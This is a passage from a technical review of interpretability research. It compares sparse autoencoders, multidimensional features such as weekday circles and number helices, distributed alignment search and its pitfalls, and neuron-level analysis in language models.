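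In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty without changing the language model. At each training step, they randomly divided the latents into groups of 8,192, found each latent's largest cosine with another in its group, and penalized the square of that cosine. With 70 active latents per token, the penalty cut absorption by 65% compared with traditional SAEs. It also reduced a measure of composition, the kind of merging that produced the "red triangle" latent, by 15%. The typical cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor was 2.7 times lower than in a BatchTopK SAE.

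The gains on editing tests were much smaller. SCR improved by 6%, while the other SAEBench tests used, including TPP and RAVEL, showed no clear advantage over traditional SAEs. So the penalty improved correlational scores and SCR, which ablates latents without running the model, but not RAVEL, which checks the model's answers.

### When features really do overlap

A penalty on overlap helps when the SAE created the overlap, as in absorption, where the "short" latent contains the direction for S. But some features probably overlap in the model itself. Suppose the model represents Spanish as (1, 0) and Portuguese as (0.6, 0.8), and each text is in one of the two languages. An SAE with these two directions needs only one active latent per text. Forcing the directions apart could give (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE can still reconstruct Portuguese exactly, but only by activating the "Spanish" latent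 at 0.6 and the other at 0.8. Ablating the "Spanish" latent would therefore damage the model's representation of a Portuguese text.

The two directions are now perpendicular, but the edit is less isolated than before, so low cosine similarity between latents is not enough to show that a dictionary is good for editing. The perpendicular pair might still be better for steering, since pushing along (0, 1) strengthens Portuguese without adding any Spanish.

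For nested features, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a different SAE design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They build on the finding that a model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, so the full "corgi" direction overlaps with "dog". Their SAE has a general latent for "dog" and a small set of specific latents attached to it, which can be active only when "dog" is. They penalize overlap only among the general latents, comparing each one's encoder direction with the others' decoder directions, and say they are unsure whether the penalty makes the latents easier to combine. The design reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE, but their experiments didn't test whether it makes edits more precise.

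*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also avoids making all directions perpendicular. Its SAE chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before choosing the latent that best explains the remainder. For a corgi, it might first choose a "dog" latent and then one for how corgis differ from dogs in general. This keeps interference low between general and specific features while letting features at the same level overlap, as Spanish and Portuguese do.

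## Are some features circles, curves or subspaces instead of single directions?

Some features need more than one dimension, so several overlapping directions can belong to the same feature. Days of the week are the standard example. Monday is close to both Sunday and Tuesday, so seven points on a circle describe the days better than seven unrelated directions. Researchers have found circles, helices and other curves in language models, and moving an activation along one of these shapes can change the model's answer in the expected way. An SAE can represent such a shape, but usually splits it into many latents that are hard to edit one at a time.

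### The circle of weekdays

Number the days from 0 for Monday and place day k at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday is about (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is about (−0.90, 0.43). Lengthening Monday's vector gives (2, 0) or (3, 0) but never Tuesday. Rotating it by 360/7 degrees, about 51, gives Tuesday, and the same rotation turns every other day into the next one. No fixed steering vector can move every day to the next. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies outside the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday.

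Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular features for days of the week and months by clustering the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones, they call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other, so a given cosine allows at most two values of the sine.

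To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. At the "Monday" token, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

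GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. A model can evidently have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

### Linear but not one-dimensional

The circle still fits the equation for a linear representation. If v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular directions in its plane, day k contributes

cos(2πk/7) v_1 + sin(2πk/7) v_2

Each point on the circle is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, and two linear probes can recover the weights. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. But the individual directions have no meaning. A reading of 0.62 along v_1 fits both Tuesday and Sunday, and any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would work as well. The circle therefore refutes the strong form of the hypothesis if features must be one-dimensional, but not if they may occupy larger subspaces.

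Probing for one day at a time would hide the circle. The reading along Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 would identify Tuesday perfectly, so someone who repeated this for each day might report seven one-dimensional features.

### Numbers and character counts

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape for the numbers 0 to 99 in three models, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. They modeled the activation for a number a as a linear combination of a itself and the pairs

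cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a single circle would make an ordinary helix, so this shape, which has several circles, is called a generalized helix. The circle with T = 10 represents a number's last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

To test the helix in GPT-J, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the real activation. Using a fit based on principal components instead raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect.

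They propose that the model adds numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. This takes more than adding two activations together, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the products require a nonlinear step. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to do most of this work. A model that adds this way has no obvious need for a separate "carry the one" variable, which might be one reason the methods in MIB had so much trouble finding it.

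However, the helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so these tasks probably use information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. This curve is a one-dimensional manifold, a smooth shape on which one coordinate, here the character count, fixes the position.

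Ablating the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change the prediction.

A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the counts lie on a curve, so an excellent linear fit doesn't show that a feature lies along a straight line. The researchers suggest that the curve is a compromise between a single line, which would make nearby counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use too many dimensions.

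### Position stored as magnitude

Circles, helices and the character curve all lie in linear subspaces, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that doesn't separate its features into subspaces. They trained small recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and store all information from earlier tokens in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens.

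The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and a different magnitude for each position. Suppose "a" has direction (1, 0), "b" has direction (0, 1), and the first token has magnitude 1 and the second 0.1. The sequence "ab" is then stored as (1, 0.1), and "ba" as (0.1, 1). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest magnitude, removes it from the vector, and continues with the next largest. There is no subspace for the second position, because every direction mixes tokens from both positions.

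The researchers tried to change chosen tokens in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence, for each size of the network's vector.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
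| Magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Magnitude edits also work in the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the representation the edit assumes. The better evidence comes from the smallest networks, where only magnitude edits work.

This is the clearest counterexample to linearity itself, but it may have little to do with language models. The scheme suits only tasks that require recalling items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, though they suggest that large language models might face similar pressure to save space.

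### How an SAE tiles a shape

Training for sparsity discourages an SAE from representing the weekdays with a few latents that span the circle's plane and are all active for every day. As in the red triangle example, one latent that points straight at a day needs less total strength than two perpendicular latents that combine to reach it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that adding such a latent can lower an L1-penalized loss even when the existing latents span the plane.

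They also prove a lower bound on how many latents an SAE needs if it can activate only k of them for a feature with d dimensions, where k is less than d:

number of latents ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here t is the feature's length, ε is the largest allowed error, and C doesn't depend on ε. Halving ε doubles the bound for a circle with one active latent and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional feature. The proof assumes that the feature varies in every direction within its subspace, so it doesn't apply in this form to a thin curve like the one for character counts.

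Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a shape. In capture, one small set of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions in the shape's subspace, reconstructs every point on the shape. In tiling, different latents cover different parts. They call this shattering if the parts barely overlap, and dilution if each point activates several partly redundant latents and no small set covers the whole shape.

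They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined shapes for days, years, colors and other concepts. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. The explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

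The tiling is neater in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to find ten latents that together closely follow the character-count curve. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports similar hill-shaped responses in SAE latents and notes that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

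Different SAEs may divide the same curve differently, as they did with subspaces in the earlier experiments on artificial data. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the decoder directions matched only weakly. But on activations from a single shape, the latents' strengths followed very similar patterns across the SAEs.

### Editing a single tile

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each weekday, pointing at that day's place on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Ablating the "Monday" latent on Monday moves the activation to (0, 0), which is equally far from every day. Adding the "Tuesday" latent at strength 1 instead gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between Monday and Tuesday in angle but 1.8 times too long. At strength 5, the angle is 43.5 degrees, still short of Tuesday's 51, and the vector is 5.7 times too long. To get Tuesday exactly, we have to turn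 the "Monday" latent off and the "Tuesday" latent on at strength 1.

With dilution, an edit may have almost no effect. Suppose three latents at −20, 0 and 20 degrees represent Monday, each with strength 0.35. Ablating the latent at 20 degrees rotates the activation by 10 degrees and shortens it from about 1 to 0.69. Monday is still the nearest day, so a model that uses the angle would probably give the same answer.

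Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why steering with single latents often fails. The geometry supports this explanation, but their steering experiments moved activations between the average points for different values instead of editing individual latents.

Tiling also can't explain all the poor results. ReFT-r1's success on AxBench shows that a single direction was often enough for steering. In the RAVEL tests, a learned mask could copy every tile of a shape at once, which would move the activation correctly from one point to another unless the tiles also carried other facts or reconstructed the shape badly. Tiling therefore explains weak edits of single latents better than it explains low scores on swaps.

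### Groups of latents as units

One response is to make a small subspace the basic unit of the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer for vision models, which groups latents into small blocks and limits the number of active blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi proposed the subspace-aware SAE, a similar design for language models. Their version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six latents. For each token, it computes the length of each group's six-entry vector, keeps the 20 longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. Using more latents within an active group doesn't count against the sparsity limit, which removes the main incentive to tile.

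They tested whether a group that detects a family of words, such as weekdays, also indicates which member is present. A classifier using one group was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for one using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. But reconstruction was slightly worse, and the groups' labels scored 83%, versus 86% to 88% for ordinary latents.

They then removed the month group's subspace from the activation in Mistral 7B, which cut the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. Removing other subspaces left it at 85% or more. In prompts where month names were unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised their probability from 6% to 79%, while the control vectors raised it to 7% at most. Results for weekdays were similar.

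This shows that the group controls whether the model names a month. The score counts every month equally, so it can't show whether moving within the group would change March to April. The experiment compared the group only with other groups and random vectors, so we also don't know whether a group works better than a set of ordinary latents. The regions with local subspaces described earlier outperformed SAEs on a stricter test in MIB, which involved swapping specific variables.

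*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested blocks on artificial activations made from 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. The best-matching block reconstructed a feature with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE's latents. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the grouped latents scored between 0.41 and 0.59, while the blocks still scored 0.77.

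Blocks still split some of the curved features, usually into two. In vision models, ablating and adding blocks had the expected effects, but Jerpelea and Ananthram had to change quite a few blocks at once because most features were spread over several. So blocks reduce the splitting they were meant to solve but don't eliminate it. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes in the artificial data from 77% to 90%. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives a more successful example, in which a single three-dimensional block reconstructs a helix that an SAE splits among many latents.

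### Moving along a curve

Another option is to use the curve as the unit and edit the position along it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, such as "Wednesday", and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with successive points on the curve, and the model's answer shifted to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday.

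Along a straight line between the same two points, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any expected answer. This happens because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, (0.05, 0.22), is close to the circle's center, where the angle gives little information about the day. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a related failure with numerical predictions. Steering in a straight line from a predicted average of 300 towards 700 made the prediction far too spread out at 500, while following the curve preserved the prediction's shape.

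The straight and curved paths in the weekday experiment end at the same point, so following the curve helps with intermediate values but not with simply changing Monday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced the whole activation, which doesn't test whether one can change the day without changing anything else. Fitting a curve requires knowing the variable and its values in advance. That is easy for weekdays, but Gurnee and colleagues expect it to be difficult for more complex concepts.

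### How much of the one-dimensional picture survives

Most of the known counterexamples are ordered quantities, such as dates, numbers and counts. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of latents in GPT-2 and found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Lee and colleagues list about a dozen studies that report linear representations of features such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and about half as many that report other shapes. These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is, since researchers choose which features to study.

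Even Bhalla and colleagues, who call manifolds ubiquitous, classify temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. Such a line can bend, as it did for age in the steering experiments, but a single direction may still be good enough for a rough edit.

If most features are one-dimensional, a larger block can mix several of them together. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that contained up to three separate linear features. They tried four methods of training dictionaries with blocks of different sizes, so that each feature could have a block that fitted it, but all four failed.

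An alternative is to keep ordinary SAEs and group their latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues found causal evidence that latents grouped this way can together preserve a circle that the model uses. They repeated their weekday edits in the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents, and measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the intended one, so a more negative number means a stronger edit. At layer 8, the result was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted circle gave 0.03.

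Latents can also help researchers discover a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking without latents and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

It is hard to tell which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by which tend to fire together and which exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of all the others. This recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and revealed a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by similarity between decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, didn't separate three known shapes, although this comparison used only three latents from each. Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.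 They judged the recovered groups by their geometry and didn't test whether moving within a group changes what the model writes.

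## Are supervised directions and subspaces better units?

Researchers using an SAE have to work out which latents belong together. With distributed alignment search (DAS), they instead choose a variable in advance and train a subspace to represent it. DAS outperformed SAE latents in nearly all the swap tests described earlier. But a subspace trained to change the output may do so through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, so a higher score doesn't necessarily make it a better unit.

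### When part of a network plays the role of a variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement a simpler algorithm. Part of the network corresponds to a variable in that algorithm if swapping the part's activations between two inputs has the same effect on the output as swapping the variable's values.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a small network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and computes whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). An obvious algorithm checks whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results.

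A test for the variable "w = x" might use (A, B, C, D) as the base input and (E, E, F, G) as the source. The variable is false in the base and true in the source. Setting it to true in the base changes the algorithm's answer from true to false, because C and D still differ. If part of the network represents this variable, copying that part's activations from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

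On this task, groups of neurons reached an accuracy of 0.73 at best, where chance is 0.5. DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer.

### How DAS works

Neurons can fail this test even when the variable is there. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network should answer "true" only if its inputs x_1 and x_2 are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h_1 = 0.94 x_1 − 0.34 x_2

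h_2 = 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2

The network outputs "true" if h_1 + h_2 is above 1.8. Input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60, and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88. Copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the output is still "false", although changing x_1 to 1 should have made it "true". Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so neither plays the role of x_1.

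DAS rotates the activations before swapping:

1. Record the activations h_base and h_source at the same place in the two runs.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source into the base.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.

If Π is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

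h = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source]

In the example, the right rotation turns the two activations back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Undoing the rotation then gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS starts from an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent until the output after each swap matches the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights don't change. Researchers choose k, the number of coordinates to copy, by hand. Mueller and colleagues save computation by learning only the k directions that the swap copies. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), also learns k.

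The formula simplifies to h = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P projects onto the subspace spanned by the k directions. The result depends only on that subspace, so the individual directions don't have to mean anything. This suits features like the circle of weekdays, because we don't have to find every latent that covers part of the circle.

### An advantage in swap tests

DAS trains its directions to produce the effect that swap tests score, whereas an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, and researchers then train a mask to choose among them. The mask is trained on the same labeled examples as DAS. A mask over 16,384 latents has one parameter per latent, which is more than the 2,304 in a single DAS direction in Gemma 2 2B. But if a latent's direction mixes country with language, the mask can only copy the mixture or leave it out, while DAS can adjust its direction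 until the swap works.

DAS needs labeled examples for each variable, and someone has to specify what every swap should do. So when DAS beats an SAE, this shows that there was a better subspace than the SAE found, but not that DAS would have found the variable if nobody had specified it in advance.

A subspace can also score perfectly as a variable that the network doesn't represent. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed on the equality network, which suggests that it does represent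 whether the two objects are equal. More generally, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 0 for the base input and 2 for the source, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both, and the model's output equals its value. Swapping the whole activation changes (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the output stays at 0. Swapping only the component along (1, 1)/√2 changes (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the output rises to 1.

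*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant, and shows that DAS finds such combinations in practice. In GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John, DAS found a direction among the neurons of one MLP layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Swapping activations along that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole layer's activation didn't reduce the preference.

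MLP layers are especially prone to this because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer. They found a direction there for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's computation.

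In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The arithmetic in the two-coordinate example is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, lowers the output to −1, so we could describe the activation as having two active pathways that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible, because it would require nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain a canceling pair. On either reading, the layer passes on no net change when the model runs normally, so the swap doesn't show that the layer contributes to the answer.

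The swap also creates an activation, (1, 1), that neither input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) separates divergences like this into harmless ones, which don't affect behavior, and ones that activate hidden pathways.

### When a part does more than the whole

The dormant pathway is an extreme case of a more common problem. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises it by 1.21, because the swap also increases the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.21, so the two effects sum to 1.

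*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the direction that separates the inputs, (1, 0), scores lower than the tilted one. DAS normally trains with a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the wanted answer rises, so it favors the tilted direction.

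One study tested single directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) on 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, with a median of 1.6 to 3 times its size, depending on the model. Changing the loss to target the effect of the whole-activation swap brought the median result within 3% of that effect, so the excess came mainly from the original loss.

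Earlier in the network, across six small models, DAS swaps had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the DAS swap had an effect where swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these effects were small. Much of the excess seems to come from attention. A DAS swap can make a later token attend more strongly to the edited position, and holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess.

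It isn't clear how much of DAS's lead over SAEs this explains. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-activation swaps and simple linear methods, not with SAE latents. Accuracy can also reflect the excess. At about half the locations where DAS had the larger effect, its accuracy was significantly higher too. But RAVEL's isolation score doesn't reward a larger effect, and DAS did well on that benchmark.

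They recommend always reporting the whole-activation swap for comparison. This is a sensible check on claims about where a model stores something, but it works less well for judging an edit to one fact, because swapping the whole activation at "Paris" changes the language along with the country.

### Non-linear maps can fit anything

DAS looks only for linear subspaces, so it would miss a representation like the one in small recurrent networks that store a token's position as a magnitude. DAS could be extended by replacing its rotation with a more flexible invertible function. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

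The proof assumes that each layer gives different inputs different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. It also assumes a countable set of possible inputs, which holds for text. An unrestricted function can then map an activation back to its input, compute the variable itself, and write the value into the coordinates that the swap will copy. After the swap, it can output an activation that leads to the required answer, so the function rather than the network implements the algorithm.

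The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that swaps can succeed in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary and John task, which only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights. In the largest model, swaps with an eight-layer map were nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

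The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss features the model stores in other ways, while unrestricted maps can find features that aren't there.

Testing on new material can help reveal memorization. The non-linear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names, as one would expect if they had memorized the names. But they did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test data isn't enough to rule it out.

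Restricting the map to a rotation also helps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument for linearity. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect in networks with random weights. DAS raised the accuracy of swaps when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-entry input, but not in small networks.

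### Higher scores in the 2025 shared task

The dilemma affects how to interpret the best MIB scores. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on MIB's methods, and one team in its causal variable track submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through a tanh function, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small MLP. The table shows their accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

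| Task and variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL: continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL: country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL: language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| MCQA: letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| MCQA: position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The new methods do much better than ordinary DAS on city facts, so DAS was not the upper bound it was treated as in some comparisons with SAEs. The organizers cite Sutter and colleagues to warn that the new methods may have learned the variables instead of finding them in the model, and they call for more controls.

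Two details make that explanation less likely, though they don't rule it out. The simple tanh version did as well as the MLP on RAVEL, so the gain there didn't depend on the more expressive function. The organizers also state that the MLP is used only during training. If the final swap is linear, the theorem about non-linear maps doesn't apply to it directly, and the extra step may have helped training find a better subspace. Running the same methods on a model with random weights, and on cities absent from training, would test this.

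### Probes and SAEs as detectors

Two well-known negative results from 2025 also favor supervised methods, but they concern detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression on the original activations, mostly under difficult conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but worse on average. Choosing from a set that included both kinds of classifier brought no consistent gain over choosing from the ordinary ones alone.

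An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make that information easier to learn from a few examples, but these experiments showed no consistent benefit. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same study, adds that future SAEs may prove more useful than current ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

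These results are important for monitoring models, but neither is a causal test. The linear probe in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly, so better detection by probes is not evidence that their directions are better units for intervention.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) accepts most of these results but argues that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody has named, even if other methods are better for acting on known concepts, as in probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. For example, an auditor might look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs, and a health researcher might look for concepts in patients' records that predict an outcome.

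The distinction makes sense because DAS can't start until someone has proposed a variable. It also fits the study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers made little progress until they looked at learned latents. In the health example, it may not matter whether the language model uses the concept, as long as the concept predicts the outcome in new patients.

SAEs still have to beat simpler methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using them to find spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, tasks close to the uses Peng and colleagues have in mind. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results.

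To support a claim about how a model works, an auditor who finds a suspicious latent must also show that the concept affects the output, and the latent's own direction may be a poor tool for that. The auditor could instead use the latent's label to write or collect examples, train a DAS subspace or a steering direction on them, and use that to test the concept's effect. The checks on dormant pathways and inflated effects would still apply.

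## Could individual neurons be the right units after all?

An SAE needs a dictionary trained on many activations, and DAS needs a variable and labeled examples. Neurons require none of this because they are already part of the model's computation, and together they describe each MLP with no reconstruction error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three reasons researchers still turned away from them. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, like the one described earlier that fires on academic citations and Korean text. Models also seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Finally, facts seemed to involve many neurons at once.

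Early measurements were discouraging too. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, cites two from 2023. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Researchers at three organizations returned to the question in late 2025 and 2026, largely by studying how neurons affect the output as well as what makes them fire.

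### What a gated neuron reads and writes

Llama, Qwen and many other current models use a gated MLP design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two reading directions and takes the dot product of each with x, the normalized residual stream:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

It then combines the two readings into one activation:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Finally, the neuron adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The vector w_out is fixed, so the input determines only how much of it the neuron adds and with which sign. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron "a context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

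SiLU(g) is close to g when g is well above zero and never falls below about −0.28, so g acts as a gate. If g = 4 and u = 2, the activation is about 7.9. If u is −2 instead, the activation is −7.9, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If g = −4 and u = 2, the activation is only −0.14. The two signs of the activation are called poles, and they can serve different functions.

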